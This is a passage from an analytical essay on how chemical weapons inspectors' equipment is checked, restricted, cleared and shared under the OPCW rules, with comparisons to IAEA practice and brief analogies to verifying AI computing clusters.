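Paragraph 29 gives the host the right to check the identity of equipment while inspectors look on. It leaves the details to the member states, which adopted them on 14 May 1997 in the OPCW's *Procedures for the Inspection of Equipment* (1997), nine days before they adopted the first list of approved equipment. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, which predates the procedures, describes paragraph 29 as a "limited right to inspect and exclude equipment" and expects the procedures to settle how long a check can take and how intrusive it can be. The procedures deal with intrusiveness in some detail but set no time limit of their own.

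Officials can start with the documents and devices that the Secretariat must attach to the equipment to show its approval. The documents include the item's description, its technical specifications and an account of how the Secretariat selects, calibrates and approves such equipment. The procedures do not define the devices, but the OPCW's 2016 table of equipment lists tamper-resistant vinyl tags and "antifraud" labels that would work, although inspectors may use them for other purposes, such as marking containers.

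The host may then examine every item, by eye or with any non-destructive test that helps show whether the item matches its description. It may also repeat the Secretariat's calibration and approval procedures. For instance, if the Secretariat calibrates an analyser with a known mixture of chemicals, the host's chemists could run the same mixture and compare the results.

The host's tests have to relate to the equipment's description, so the host can test most thoroughly where the specification is strict. The specification for the satellite positioning receiver bans it from emitting signals, so a host that listens for them is clearly testing whether the receiver conforms. The notebook computer's specification has no such ban, so the host has a weaker legal basis for searching it for a radio, even though the notebook is the more worrying device.

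The host may examine both hardware and software, provided that it does not change any stored data that the instrument needs to work properly. The host would find this hard to do with a notebook computer. Starting a computer changes files such as its logs, so a careful technician would prefer to leave it off, remove the disk and read it on another machine. If the inspectors have encrypted the disk, they have to unlock it first, which may expose their inviolable notes as well as their programs. The host would therefore probably need the inspectors' help to check their software, which is a problem if it does not trust them.

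The procedures forbid any test that would disable an item or interfere with its functions. A team leader who thinks a test might do so must tell the host, who must take the leader's suggestions into account. But nobody at the airport has the authority to settle a disagreement about whether, say, an X-ray would harm a detector.

Inspectors must be present throughout the examination, which is their main protection against tampering, and must not delay it unnecessarily.

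### Inviolable equipment and a twelve-hour limit

Paragraph 11(d) of the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules makes approved equipment inviolable "subject to provisions contained in this Convention". The procedures grant the right to examine equipment "without prejudice to" its inviolability. Each rule is subject to the other, and neither establishes exactly how far the host's examination may go. The most natural reading is probably that officials may handle and test an item in front of the inspectors, but may not take it away or copy the inspectors' data.

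The negotiators knew that people could abuse this protection. When one state demands a challenge inspection of another, it may send an observer, who has most of the inspectors' privileges but not the inviolability of equipment and samples. According to the US government, this exclusion is meant to prevent observers from carrying unauthorised items in or out under diplomatic protection.

The host also has limited time for the check. Paragraph 29 allows it only "without prejudice to the prescribed time-frames", and under paragraph 36 the host must help the team reach the site within 12 hours of landing. Those 12 hours also have to cover passport checks, the handover of the team's written instructions and the journey.

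*Chemical Industry Inspections*, a training manual from India's National Authority CWC, shows how little time a host may have to check equipment. It reproduces a specimen notification in which four inspectors land at 12:45 with about 150 kg of equipment, filling about a cubic metre. Their host would have to get them to the site by 00:45, twelve hours later. India receives all its inspectors in Delhi, however far away the plant is. If an onward flight and drive took seven hours, five would remain for everything else. Even if officials spent all five checking a consignment of 100 items, they would have only three minutes for each. In that time they could read a serial number and look for a broken seal, but they could hardly examine a computer program.

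The 12-hour limit binds the host, so a host that insists on a long examination risks breaking the treaty. A slow check gives the plant longer to prepare, but it does not shorten the inspection, because the permitted period starts only when the team reaches the site. At a site with five days' notice, another hour or two would probably make little difference. It could matter more in a challenge inspection, where the notice is much shorter.

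The deadline for challenge inspections is looser. The host has 36 hours to bring the team to the edge of the site, or 24 if it has declared the facility, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*. It may also negotiate what inspectors do inside, including which equipment they use. A host therefore has more time to study the instruments, and more say over them, when another state has accused it of cheating. The negotiators probably accepted this because a challenge inspection can reach military sites that have nothing to do with chemical weapons.

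### Refusing an item

A host may exclude an item if it does not match the description of approved equipment for that type of inspection or if it lacks the Secretariat's authentication documents and devices. Because the examination has to satisfy the host, the host in effect makes the first decision. In a routine inspection, however, the host may not reject an item that passes merely because it dislikes what the item can do or who made it.

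A dispute could arise, for example, over the Apple AirTag in the OPCW Secretariat's notice of April 2026. The tag matches the notice, but its radio signal conflicts with the GPS specification that the member states approved. A host that wanted to exclude the tag would seem to have a good case, because the treaty gives the Conference the power to approve the equipment list, and the Secretariat's notice cannot change the list.

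An excluded item stays at the point of entry under joint control or a joint seal, meaning a closure that neither side can open without the other noticing. The inspectors get it back when they leave the country. India's manual tells officials to use a lock as well. Without the joint seal, a host could exclude an instrument to get hold of it and spend several days taking it apart.

The inspectors meanwhile have to work without the item. The procedures do not provide for a replacement, though the team could ask to use the host's own equipment. A dishonest host could exploit this by finding fault with the label on a mass spectrometer just before an inspection in which the team planned to take samples. The main deterrent is publicity within the OPCW, because the inspection report must record every exclusion and the host's reasons, any discussion of how to examine the equipment, and any other incident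 during the check. In the report template that the UK government reproduces for companies, the team enters the type and identification number of each excluded item under "incidents".

No exclusion or dispute of this kind appears to be on the public record. Inspection reports are confidential, so this is weak evidence that none has occurred. The UK government, which hosts about ten inspections a year, reports that most end without incident or unresolved issues. Exclusions are therefore probably uncommon, at least in Britain.

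### When a host alleges misuse

The host may check the equipment again on departure. If it has found that somebody modified an item during the visit, or used it for something the inspection did not require, it first has to raise the matter with the team leader. If the two cannot settle it, the item stays at the point of exit under joint control or a joint seal until they can resolve the matter in the presence of a Secretariat representative.

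The procedures apply only when the host has "demonstrated" the misuse, so suspicion is not enough. Some misuse is easy to demonstrate. For example, an escort might photograph an inspector filming a building unrelated to the inspection, or a radio log might show an unauthorised transmission. It would be much harder to demonstrate that an instrument has secretly copied the host's data, because the best evidence would be inside the instrument, and the host would have to find it without dismantling anything that might then stop working.

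The procedures set no deadline for resolving such a case and name nobody to judge it, so an item could in principle stay under seal for years. This would protect the host, because any stolen data would stay in the country unless the item had already transmitted them. The inspectors could not use the item, but the seal would prevent the host from altering it.

A host that suspects a more general abuse of diplomatic privileges can also consult the Director-General under paragraph 13. If the two determine that an abuse took place, the consultations are meant to prevent another. Paragraph 13 does not provide for returning or destroying information that has already left.

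### Practice in Britain, India and the United States

In Britain, the team usually lands at whichever of six designated airports is closest to the plant. A technical adviser from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory at Porton Down, the government's centre for research on chemical defence, goes through the equipment with one of the inspectors, comparing it with the team's written instructions and the lists of approved equipment for that inspection. They have to break the seals on the holdalls to do this, and may reseal them before the drive to the plant.

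The seals matter to the inspectors because the equipment is out of their custody for part of the journey. Some of it may travel as cargo, and at the airport the host's baggage handlers could reach it before the inspectors do. An intact seal is therefore evidence to both sides that no one has tampered with the equipment, though how strong that evidence is depends on the quality of the seal.

When the inspectors plan to analyse samples, their equipment goes directly to the plant, and the British check it there. The treaty provides for the check at the point of entry, but the change probably suits everyone, because a mass spectrometer is awkward to unpack in an airport and the adviser can watch the inspectors set it up at the plant. The drawback for the host is that the inspectors' most capable equipment crosses the country before anyone has examined it.

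Under India's manual, escort officers check that the seal on every container is intact and that serial numbers match the information from the Secretariat. Neither the British guide nor the Indian manual states how long the check should take. Neither describes a routine examination of software or the inside of an instrument, although the procedures allow some examination of both.

The United States goes further. Inspection teams arrive at Washington Dulles airport, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Defense Department, processes their equipment, even for inspections of commercial sites, where the Bureau of Industry and Security leads the host team. When the agency advertised a contract for this work, it wanted staff who could ensure that items were "identical" to those on a certified equipment list (Defense Threat Reduction Agency, 2003). The same programme covered foreign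 inspectors' equipment under the nuclear treaty START and the Treaty on Open Skies, which let states fly over each other's territory with cameras. The staff therefore gained experience with several kinds of inspection.

The United States began certifying inspection equipment before the first inspectors arrived. According to *Technical Equipment Inspection (TEI) During Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Baseline*, US specialists had analysed proposed equipment for several years before the treaty entered into force. In June 1997 they visited the OPCW's warehouse in The Hague and examined equipment for safety, environmental effects and "technical security", which presumably included its potential for spying. They certified some of it for use at American facilities. Officials at the point of entry then checked that each team's equipment was consistent with what the specialists had seen.

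This makes the check at the airport much more useful. An official who has only a written description can tell that a black box is the right model, but one who also has photographs, weights and measurements from The Hague may notice an extra antenna or a different circuit board. It is unclear, though, what the United States could do about an item that its specialists had declined to certify. If the item matched its approved description and had the right papers, paragraph 29 would give no ground for excluding it. The government could ask the Secretariat not to bring the item, and the Secretariat might well agree to avoid an argument.

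### Crypto AG and the limits of identity

All these checks test whether an instrument is what the Secretariat claims it is. They do not show whether it also does anything else, which a host wants to know too. This gap may seem to matter little for a tape measure, but it matters more for the encryption equipment that the Secretariat announced on 13 August 2015.

The OPCW's 2016 table lists three products of the Swiss firm Crypto AG under secure voice telephones: the HC-9100, which works with Samsung mobile phones; the HC-9300, for desks; and the HC-7835, which encrypts mobile data. Inspectors could use them from 13 September 2015. They were presumably meant to let a team speak with The Hague and send it data without interception.

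In February 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF, drawing on internal intelligence documents, reported that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly owned Crypto AG. The agencies earned millions from the firm while it gave them access to its customers' encrypted messages, according to SecurityWeek's summary of the findings, *Switzerland Investigating Alleged CIA, German Front Company*. The firm sold equipment to more than 120 countries, according to the Post's investigation (copy hosted by MuckRock). DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm* reports that the Germans left in 1993 but the CIA stayed until the firm's liquidation in 2018. The CIA was therefore still involved when the Secretariat announced the three devices.

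Switzerland opened an investigation. In November 2020 the parliamentary delegation that oversees the Swiss intelligence services reported that the country's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the firm.

There appears to be no public evidence that the OPCW's units were weak or that anyone used them to eavesdrop on inspectors, but there also appears to be none that the units were sound. The firm's ownership is not enough to show that they were weak, because the firm did not weaken every machine it sold. A cautious host would still have had reason to suspect the units if it had known who owned the firm.

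Officials at an airport would have had almost no chance of finding such a weakness. An encryption device scrambles a message with a secret key, and an eavesdropper without the key has to try the possible keys one by one. Suppose a device appears to choose among 2<sup>128</sup> keys but has a hidden flaw that restricts it to 2<sup>40</sup>, in a pattern that only its designers know. A computer that tries a billion keys a second would need about 10<sup>22</sup> years to try all 2<sup>128</sup> keys, but only 18 minutes to try 2<sup>40</sup>. The weakened device would still have the right label and genuine papers, and a test call would sound clear at the other end. It would not need an extra chip or radio transmitter, so X-rays and radio receivers would reveal nothing unusual.

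The treaty's rules are mainly meant to protect the host and the inspectors from each other, but here a third party could have listened to both. If a team telephoned The Hague about a plant's production, the eavesdropper would learn the host's secrets even though the inspectors and the Secretariat had done nothing wrong and the Secretariat's certificates were honest.

According to DW, the Soviet Union and China did not buy the firm's encryption machines, which kept their messages out of reach. A state that receives inspectors cannot protect itself this way, because paragraph 29 does not let it exclude an item because of who made it. This would be a serious omission in rules for AI clusters, since a government is unlikely to accept network equipment from a maker it suspects of working for a rival, however good the documentation is.

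### Longer study before the inspectors arrive

A defender of the treaty's arrangements could reply that nobody expects officials to discover hidden functions in a few hours at an airport. Officials can familiarise themselves with the equipment beforehand in The Hague, as the American specialists did. They can measure its radio emissions, ask how it stores data and learn what a normal unit looks like. This is probably enough to find many features that a manufacturer has not tried to hide, such as a camera's internal memory.

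More time to examine an instrument helps much less if its designer deliberately concealed something and expected customers to look. Crypto AG's customers had its machines in their own buildings for years and could use and examine them freely, without any inspector watching, yet many went on using them.

Familiarisation also concerns a sample of the equipment, while the inspectors may arrive with another unit of the same model. The two methods of checking therefore fail in different cases:

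| What has happened | Papers, seals and serial numbers | Comparison with a unit studied earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody packed the wrong model | Should reveal it | Should reveal it |
| Somebody altered the item on the way | Reveal it if the seal shows damage | Reveals it if the change is visible or measurable |
| Somebody altered the item in the Secretariat's store | Probably reveal nothing | Reveals it only if the earlier unit was unaltered and the difference shows |
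| The manufacturer built in a hidden function | Reveal nothing | Reveals nothing, because both units have it |

To find a function that the manufacturer has hidden, specialists would have to understand the design, not just compare units. They would want the circuit diagrams, the source code and some units to take apart. The treaty's procedures cannot provide units to take apart at the airport, because the inspectors need their instruments in working order. A partial answer from nuclear arms control is to bring spare units and let the host choose at random which ones to dismantle.

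## Use on site and clearing of equipment before departure

Even after an instrument passes the check at the airport, inspectors may not be allowed to use it for part of the inspection. Paragraph 27 lets them bring approved equipment "onto the inspection site", but does not guarantee that they may use it everywhere. When the work is over, the host can also insist that the equipment contain no information unrelated to chemical weapons when it leaves. As a last resort, the host can keep the equipment.

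### Restrictions on use

A host can restrict the use of an item for safety or confidentiality. Paragraph 43 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules requires inspectors to follow the site's safety regulations, which could ban most notebook computers from areas with a risk of explosion. Under the OPCW's 2010 decision, inspectors in such a case should consult the host and adopt another procedure that still achieves the goals of the inspection. For example, they could write readings on paper and type them up outside.

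Under paragraph 13 of the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the treaty, the host may take whatever measures it considers necessary to protect confidentiality, provided that it still demonstrates its compliance. The 2010 decision confirms that these measures may include restrictions on equipment. For example, a company might allow a camcorder in the plant but not in the control room, where the screens show the settings of every process, and offer to photograph the one screen that the inspectors need.

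The two sides can settle such restrictions in advance in a facility agreement, which covers inspections at one site. The OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Schedule 1 Facilities* (1998) includes a table where the parties enter, for each item of equipment, where or when the restriction applies, the reason for it, and an alternative if the inspectors require one. The OPCW's Executive Council must approve the agreement, but representatives of the two sides can later change this table themselves, and each side then has four weeks to withdraw its consent. This makes the restrictions much easier to update for new devices than the approved list.

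Neither the decision nor the model agreement names anybody to judge whether an alternative is good enough. But a host that restricts too much takes a risk. The UK government warns companies that inspectors may report an "uncertainty" if they do not get enough access to verify that a site makes no Schedule 1 chemicals. Such reports are very rare, and they attract a lot of attention because they suggest to other members that the state is violating the treaty. A ban on an essential instrument could presumably lead to the same kind of report.

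### Coded messages and the right to observe

The inspectors' right to send coded messages to headquarters in The Hague may conflict with paragraph 49, which lets the host observe "all verification activities". If those activities include telephone calls to headquarters, the host has a right to observe the calls but cannot understand them when they are in code.

The member states noticed this problem but did not solve it. A footnote in the OPCW's 2010 decision says that the use of secure telephones requires "further consideration" because of paragraph 49, and the footnote still stands more than 15 years later.

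One can read paragraph 49 narrowly, as covering what inspectors do at the plant, such as taking samples, but not their discussions with headquarters. This reading fits better with the inviolability of their papers and correspondence. It also makes practical sense, because a host that could listen to those discussions would learn which building the team found suspicious and might remove evidence from it overnight.

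The host can reply that data also leave by telephone. The OPCW (2017) promises in its *Policy on Confidentiality* that information the host considers confidential will leave the site only if the host has consented or received a copy. The host cannot check that a coded message complies. A slow connection would not help much, because at 9,600 bits per second, the highest data rate in the specification for secure telephones, a one-megabyte diagram takes about 14 minutes to send.

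Inspectors normally stay in contact with headquarters while they work. The OPCW (2025) reports that its Situation Centre supports teams in the field around the clock and maintains secure communications with them. In Britain, inspectors ask for a fax line to send a situation report to The Hague at the end of each day.

As a possible compromise, the host could record the coded traffic and the inspectors could hand over the key after the inspection. Inspectors would then know that the host could discover a leak, though not prevent it. But the host would also learn what had made them suspicious, which could help a cheating host prepare for the next visit. The treaty does not require anything like this. The confidentiality policy allows staff to send confidential information by telecommunications only for a clear operational need, and the host has to trust them to comply.

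### An identical copy for the host

The rules for clearing equipment are in decision C-I/DEC.51, the OPCW's *Measures in Relation to Approved Equipment Following Completion of Inspection Activities* (1997). The member states adopted it on 16 May 1997, two days after they adopted the procedures for the check at the point of entry. It covers dangerous chemicals on the equipment and information unrelated to the inspection, such as a file on a disk or a trace of a substance in a filter. Either side can ask for cleaning, and if the host wants it done at the site, the inspection period can be extended.

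Before they leave, the inspectors must give the host a list of everything they are taking away. If they have recorded data on a disk, tape or memory card, they must also give the host an identical copy of the data. The host can then see what they recorded without searching an inviolable computer. Under the OPCW's confidentiality policy, anything the team gathered but did not list and copy counts as irrelevant to the inspection. The team must return it or destroy it under the host's supervision.

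The copying rule does not apply to system software and other OPCW data that the Secretariat has sealed and certified, provided they are in read-only memory or on another medium on which inspectors cannot record. The OPCW therefore does not have to give its own programs to every host. Without these conditions, inspectors could hide a plant's data among the program files, where the host would not see it.

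In 1997, a program on a CD-ROM would have easily met the first condition. A modern notebook usually keeps its operating system on the same rewritable disk as the user's files, so on a strict reading the host could demand a copy of the whole disk. If the disk is encrypted, an identical copy is useless to the host without the key. The inspectors could give the host decrypted copies of the files instead, but the host could not be sure it had received all of them. It would be better to start the notebook from a sealed read-only device and save the data on a separate disk that was empty at the start of the inspection. The inspectors could unlock the data disk in front of the host, and the host could copy all of it without receiving any OPCW software.

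The rule for chemical analyses is stricter. If the inspectors find none of the chemicals they were looking for, the sample, the computer file and any printouts count as irrelevant, and the team may not keep them. This is reassuring for an honest company, but if the Secretariat later found that the instrument had been faulty, it could not go back to the measurement. The inspectors still have the right to send a sample to an outside laboratory.

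### A stray diagram on a notebook computer

Suppose staff at a Schedule 2 plant give the inspectors a folder of batch records, and an inspector copies it to the team's notebook. By mistake, the folder also contains a flow diagram for making a pigment, which is unrelated to the inspection. Under the confidentiality policy, inspectors should not record such sensitive material. Even relevant flow diagrams may stay at the plant, for instance in a container that the two sides can only open together. On the last day, an official looks through the host's copy of the data and finds the pigment diagram.

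The two sides first have to agree that the diagram is irrelevant. The inspectors might argue that the reactor it shows could also produce a Schedule 1 chemical. If the inspectors still hold this view after full consultation, the host cannot keep the information out of their preliminary findings, but it can decide how highly the OPCW must classify it. If both sides agree that the diagram is irrelevant, the decision provides four ways of dealing with the notebook.

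The host asks the team leader to have the diagram removed on site, and the inspectors do this while the host watches. Deleting a file usually leaves its contents on the disk until something overwrites them, so the host supervises the transfer of the relevant records to a new disk that both sides accept, and the inspectors wipe the old one. If the host is satisfied, no further action is needed.

**Transfer to The Hague.** The host may not be satisfied with ordinary overwriting, because it can miss spare memory cells in solid-state disks. The two sides can then agree to send the notebook to the Secretariat under a joint seal. The host may send a representative to be present when the Secretariat opens the seal and stay until the diagram is gone. Otherwise, the Secretariat follows its standard procedure. The disadvantage for the host is that the diagram leaves the country, and only the seal can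 show whether anybody read it on the way.

In an "exceptional case", the host may instead keep detachable parts, such as a notebook computer's disk. It then supplies an identical disk that the Secretariat accepts, or pays for one if it cannot supply it. The notebook with its new disk still counts as approved equipment when officials check it at the airport.

**Keeping the notebook.** The host might suspect that a chip soldered to the notebook's main board holds a copy of the diagram. If the two sides cannot agree on a transfer or on keeping parts, the host may keep the whole machine in "very exceptional cases". It must then provide an identical notebook or, if that is not feasible, pay the full cost of an immediate replacement. It must do so before the team leaves the country, or at the latest seven days afterwards.

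The host may not study the equipment it keeps. The OPCW's decision requires the host to dispose of retained equipment to the inspectors' satisfaction before they leave the site. For example, both sides might watch a shredder destroy a disk. Without this rule, a host could deliberately slip a secret diagram into a folder so that it could keep and study an OPCW computer.

In a dispute, then, the inspectors decide what is relevant, but the host decides whether the hardware leaves the site. The decision does not define "exceptional", but the inspectors must record each use of these measures in their preliminary findings, so the Secretariat would notice if a host retained a notebook after every visit.

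The replacement disk is a risk for the inspectors. A disk contains a small processor with its own software, and the host's intelligence service could have altered that software to change or leak data at the next inspection, perhaps in another country. The disk would still look and work like a normal one. The Secretariat could protect itself by throwing the disk away as soon as the team returned. It could also send spare disks with every team and ask the host for money instead of a replacement, although the decision treats payment as the second choice.

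### What is easy to clear, and what is impossible

These rules work best for instruments with removable memory. A host that keeps a camera's memory card has to buy a replacement card, but a host that distrusts an instrument with built-in memory may have to pay for the whole instrument. Removable memory also lets the inspectors keep using the rest of the equipment. If the memory can't be removed, the next best option is a reliable way to clear it. For example, the OPCW's specification for satellite positioning receivers requires that the memory can be checked and cleared when the inspectors leave the site.

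Clearing equipment does not remove what inspectors remember. The confidentiality policy recognises that people can acquire information through their senses merely by being at a site. Each employee therefore has to sign a secrecy agreement, and the OPCW considers how well inspectors have kept confidentiality when it evaluates their work. The Director-General can also waive an inspector's immunity if the immunity would impede the course of justice. These measures may deter inspectors from leaking information, but the host cannot recover information once it has leaked.

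How much this matters depends on the secret. An inspector who looked at the pigment diagram for ten minutes might forget most of the temperatures and pressures but remember an unusual catalyst, which could be the valuable part. In an AI cluster, nobody could memorise a trillion weights, but an engineer could remember a new training method that takes two sentences to explain. Destroying disks would therefore protect a developer's weights much better than its ideas.

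The measures also do not protect data that the inspectors have already sent. If the inspectors had transmitted the diagram to The Hague on the second evening, shredding their disk on the fourth day would not affect the Secretariat's copy. Under the confidentiality policy, the Secretariat would have to give that copy its highest classification unless the host decided otherwise. The host could ask the Secretariat to destroy the copy but could not destroy it itself.

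## Equipment that the host supplies or operates

A host that worries about what the inspectors' instruments record may prefer to lend its own. These stay at the site, so nobody has to wipe or shred anything on the last day of the inspection. But the inspectors then have to rely on equipment that belongs to the party they are inspecting, so the treaty lets them borrow equipment but does not require them to.

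### A weaker duty

Under paragraph 30 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules, inspectors may ask to use equipment at the site that does not belong to the Secretariat if they find it necessary. The host must comply "to the extent it can", which is a much weaker duty than its duty to admit approved equipment.

The US government reads the phrase as allowing a state to refuse simply because a private company does not want inspectors to use its equipment. The text does not clearly allow this, since a government with the legal power to compel the company arguably "can" comply. A refusal usually does little harm, because the inspectors can use their own instruments. It matters more when they have no equivalent, for example if they want to weigh a loaded lorry.

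Only the inspectors can invoke paragraph 30. The host may offer its analyser, but the paragraph gives it no right to make the team use it. If it did, a cheating host could always supply an instrument that gave the answer it wanted.

### Work that the host's staff do

The treaty also gives the host's staff several jobs that inspectors might otherwise do themselves.

| Task | Who does it | What the host owes |
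|---|---|---|
| Photographs (paragraph 48) | The host's representatives | Must take the pictures that inspectors request |
| Samples (52) | The host's representatives, or the inspectors if both sides agree in advance | Must take the samples that inspectors request |
| Chemical analysis (53) | The inspectors, or somebody else in their presence if they ask | Must help on request, under agreed procedures |
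| Messages to The Hague (44) | The inspectors, with their own equipment | Inspectors may request access to other lines |
| Running the plant (40) | Only the plant's staff | Must carry out requests "to the extent possible" |

The US government gives the same reason for the rules on photographs and samples, which is to reduce opportunities to collect anything unconnected with the inspection.

One side can also own a tool that the other side operates. Under the OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Chemical Weapons Destruction Facilities* (2000), the inspectors supply an instant camera that takes two identical pictures in a row. Where that camera would break safety rules, the host supplies a suitable one if possible. If no camera is safe there, the host has to explain why in writing and propose an alternative, and the explanation goes into the inspection report.

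Sampling gives a dishonest host more room to cheat. An attentive inspector might notice a worker opening the wrong tap, but would not see that staff had flushed the pipe with solvent the night before. Under the OPCW's model agreement for Schedule 1 facilities, the two sides agree on sampling points in advance, taking into account those the plant already uses. Using existing points avoids cutting new openings into pipes, but agreeing on them in advance also lets a dishonest host know which ones to prepare.

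The ban on inspectors operating the plant also affects the tools they borrow from it. The UK government tells companies that inspectors will not operate any of the site's equipment, but may want to watch staff take samples or count stock. So if inspectors in Britain borrow a scale, a plant worker probably weighs a drum while an inspector reads the display.

A telephone line is the easiest equipment for inspectors to borrow from the host. British companies provide one with international access if they can. Inspectors who encrypt their messages do not need to trust the line. The host can still cut it, but the inspectors would notice.

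### What hosts supply

The British guide also asks companies for power points, a shredder and any special protective clothing. If the team plans to analyse samples, it needs a water supply and preferably a fume cupboard (a ventilated cabinet for handling dangerous chemicals).

Less is public about measuring instruments. Both model agreements include a table for equipment that the host provides, but the tables are blank. Hosts would probably list scales, flow meters and laboratory analysers, because plants need these for their own work. For Schedule 1 facilities, the host lists what it volunteers to lend and on what conditions, including any cost. Inspectors request an item on a written form, which has space for the host's comments and the inspectors' remarks about what they received.

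Inspectors have stronger rights at plants that destroy chemical weapons. They may use and inspect the instruments that the host uses to monitor the destruction process, and have those instruments tested in their presence. Inspectors need to verify conditions such as pressure, temperature and the concentration of the chemicals that break down the agent. Installing separate gauges for them could require more openings in pipes full of nerve agent, so it makes sense to share the plant's. The plant also needs accurate readings to run safely, so a host that showed inspectors false readings would have to keep a true set for its operators.

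### How to test a borrowed instrument

Before using a borrowed item at a Schedule 1 facility, inspectors may check that it performs like similar approved equipment. If the approved list has nothing similar, they may check that it suits the purpose. At destruction plants, the host's staff maintain and calibrate the instruments that are part of the process while inspectors watch. Inspectors may also test whether an instrument can do what the host claims.

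The OPCW's agreement for those plants requires an inspector to sign each measurement. The host may certify on the spot that the measurement is accurate, which would make it awkward to dispute later. If the two sides get different results and cannot resolve the difference, each records its method and result.

These checks vary in strength. Calibration records show how an instrument has behaved, but they are much stronger evidence if they come from an outside laboratory rather than the plant. Repeating a measurement reveals random errors but not deliberate ones, because a rigged instrument can give the same false answer every time. Testing a reference sample is a better check. Inspectors could give the plant's chemist two unlabelled vials, only one of which contains a known scheduled chemical. An analyser rigged always to show "absent" would give the wrong result for the vial containing the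 chemical.

A second measurement elsewhere is better still. If inspectors send part of a sample off-site, at least two OPCW-designated laboratories must analyse it.

### A scale that adds ten kilograms

Suppose a warehouse holds 40 drums of a Schedule 2 chemical, each of which should weigh 200 kg. The host has secretly taken 10 kg from each, or 400 kg in total. It has also altered the electronics of the warehouse scale to add 10 kg to any load above 150 kg, so the display shows 200 kg for each 190 kg drum.

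The inspectors have brought a certified 20 kg weight. On the empty scale, it reads 20 kg. When they put it on top of a drum, the display rises from 200 to 220 kg. Both results look right, but the second test can't reveal the false 10 kg because it measures only the difference between two readings that both include it.

To expose the fraud, the inspectors need a known load of about 200 kg. A team is unlikely to carry ten 20 kg weights, since the four inspectors in India's specimen notification brought only about 150 kg of equipment in total. But the inspectors could fill ten bags with sand until each gives the same reading as the certified weight, then put all ten on the scale together. An accurate scale would show 200 kg, while the rigged one shows 210 kg. Even if each bag were off by 0.1 kg, the total would be off by at most 1 kg.

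A more careful cheat might add the 10 kg only to loads between 185 and 195 kg, so that the ten bags read correctly. The inspectors could catch this by adding the last bag's sand a little at a time and watching for a sudden jump. The cheat might instead use a hidden switch to turn the fraud off during tests. The inspectors could then pour the sand into an ordinary drum and weigh it among the others, though it would be hard to hide this from the staff who move the drums.

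Even a perfectly accurate scale measures only weight. The host could have replaced the missing chemical with water, which inspectors would need samples to detect. Or it could have brought the same drum back under a different label, which they would need tags or seals to detect.

### How nuclear inspectors share equipment

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has gone further in sharing instruments. *Enhanced Data Authentication System*, a paper on a device for copying operators' data, notes that nuclear inspections normally depend on measurements fully independent of the operator's. But modern plants are large and automated, their instruments are expensive, and the IAEA's standard agreement with states commits it to avoid unnecessary duplication.

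In *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, Tolk and Zendel (2009) write that sharing equipment saves money, exposes inspectors to less radiation, and can provide data that they could not easily get with their own instruments. But an operator that knows exactly how an instrument performs may find it easier to deceive inspectors, and outsiders may doubt that the IAEA's conclusions are independent.

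The IAEA controls the shared instrument almost as if it were its own. A senior official must approve each arrangement, and specialists must look for ways to defeat the equipment as the two sides will use it. The instrument stays under seal, and the operator may touch it only when an inspector is present. The IAEA installs all software updates. IAEA staff must also maintain the parts that matter for security, according to *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008).

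The specialists assume that the operator has its government's help, knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys, can practise on a copy, and can counterfeit a damaged case exactly. They also assume that it can leave the instrument alone and change what is being measured, for instance by adding shielding or another radiation source. Tolk and Zendel write that operators often ask why the IAEA does not trust them. They reply that such trust would let an operator alter the data.

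The main protection for the data is a digital signature. A processor near the sensor uses a secret key to calculate a code from each reading, and inspectors later check that the code matches the reading. Someone without the key cannot change the reading and produce a new code that fits. As Tolk and colleagues explain, signed data can then travel over ordinary cables, and at one or more sites they pass through the host country's network and are stored on its computers. Until a reading is signed, every cable that carries it must run inside a tamper-indicating pipe. At one facility the designers overlooked this, and workers had to fit several hundred metres of pipe afterwards.

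The IAEA also delays giving operators the data. Suppose its scale happens to show 1,002 kg for a container that holds 1,000 kg. An operator that saw the reading before declaring the amount could remove 2 kg and declare 1,000 kg, and the scale would then show 1,000 kg. The operator should therefore declare the amount before it sees the measurement.

Instruments that do not meet these requirements can still be useful. Tolk and Zendel say that the IAEA may use data from an operator's "non-trusted" equipment to check whether other information is consistent. Chemical inspectors could sensibly treat most readings from borrowed tools the same way.

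### Copying the data from a plant's own scale

The Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS) is a box that gives inspectors a signed copy of the data from an operator's instrument. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, developed it with Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate.

A box on the cable between an instrument and the plant's computer copies each message, adds the time, signs and encrypts the result, and sends it to the inspectors' computer. *AS41* (Thomas and Hymel, 2016) describes an electronic isolator that lets signals pass only towards the inspectors, so the inspectors cannot use the box to interfere with the plant. The plant's own signal continues even if the box loses power.

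Engineers tested two boxes at Springfields, a British nuclear fuel factory, at a gate where cylinders of uranium hexafluoride enter and leave. One copied data from a barcode scanner and the other from a weighing scale. *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* (Thomas, Hymel and colleagues, 2017) reports that over nine months the boxes recorded 698 scans and 663 weighings, all of which matched the operator's records. The operator was satisfied that the boxes had not disturbed the plant.

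This is good evidence that the boxes copy correctly, but little evidence that the scale was right, because both sets of records came from the same instrument. Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues explain in *Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* that the second box received its data from the scale's display terminal, a position they had agreed with the operator. If somebody had altered that terminal, as in the warehouse example, the box would have signed the false weight. Connecting the box closer to the sensor would leave less equipment between them for a cheat to alter.

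The test paper describes other limits:

- Because the box may only listen, it cannot ask for a garbled message again. It could in theory misread a character and so record the wrong cylinder, although the testers never saw this happen in months of trying.
- The operator must be able to bypass the box at any time, for any reason. During a bypass, the inspectors might see only what looks like an idle scale. A barcode without a matching weight would be a clue, unless the operator bypassed both boxes.
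- Inspectors might want a separate study of how an adversary could defeat the box before they rely on it.

The host also worries that individually harmless readings can together reveal a secret. If a cylinder weighs 3 tonnes when it arrives and 1 tonne when it leaves, the plant has used 2 tonnes of material. After several months, inspectors could estimate the plant's output from the weights recorded at the gate alone.

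### When borrowing is worth the loss of assurance

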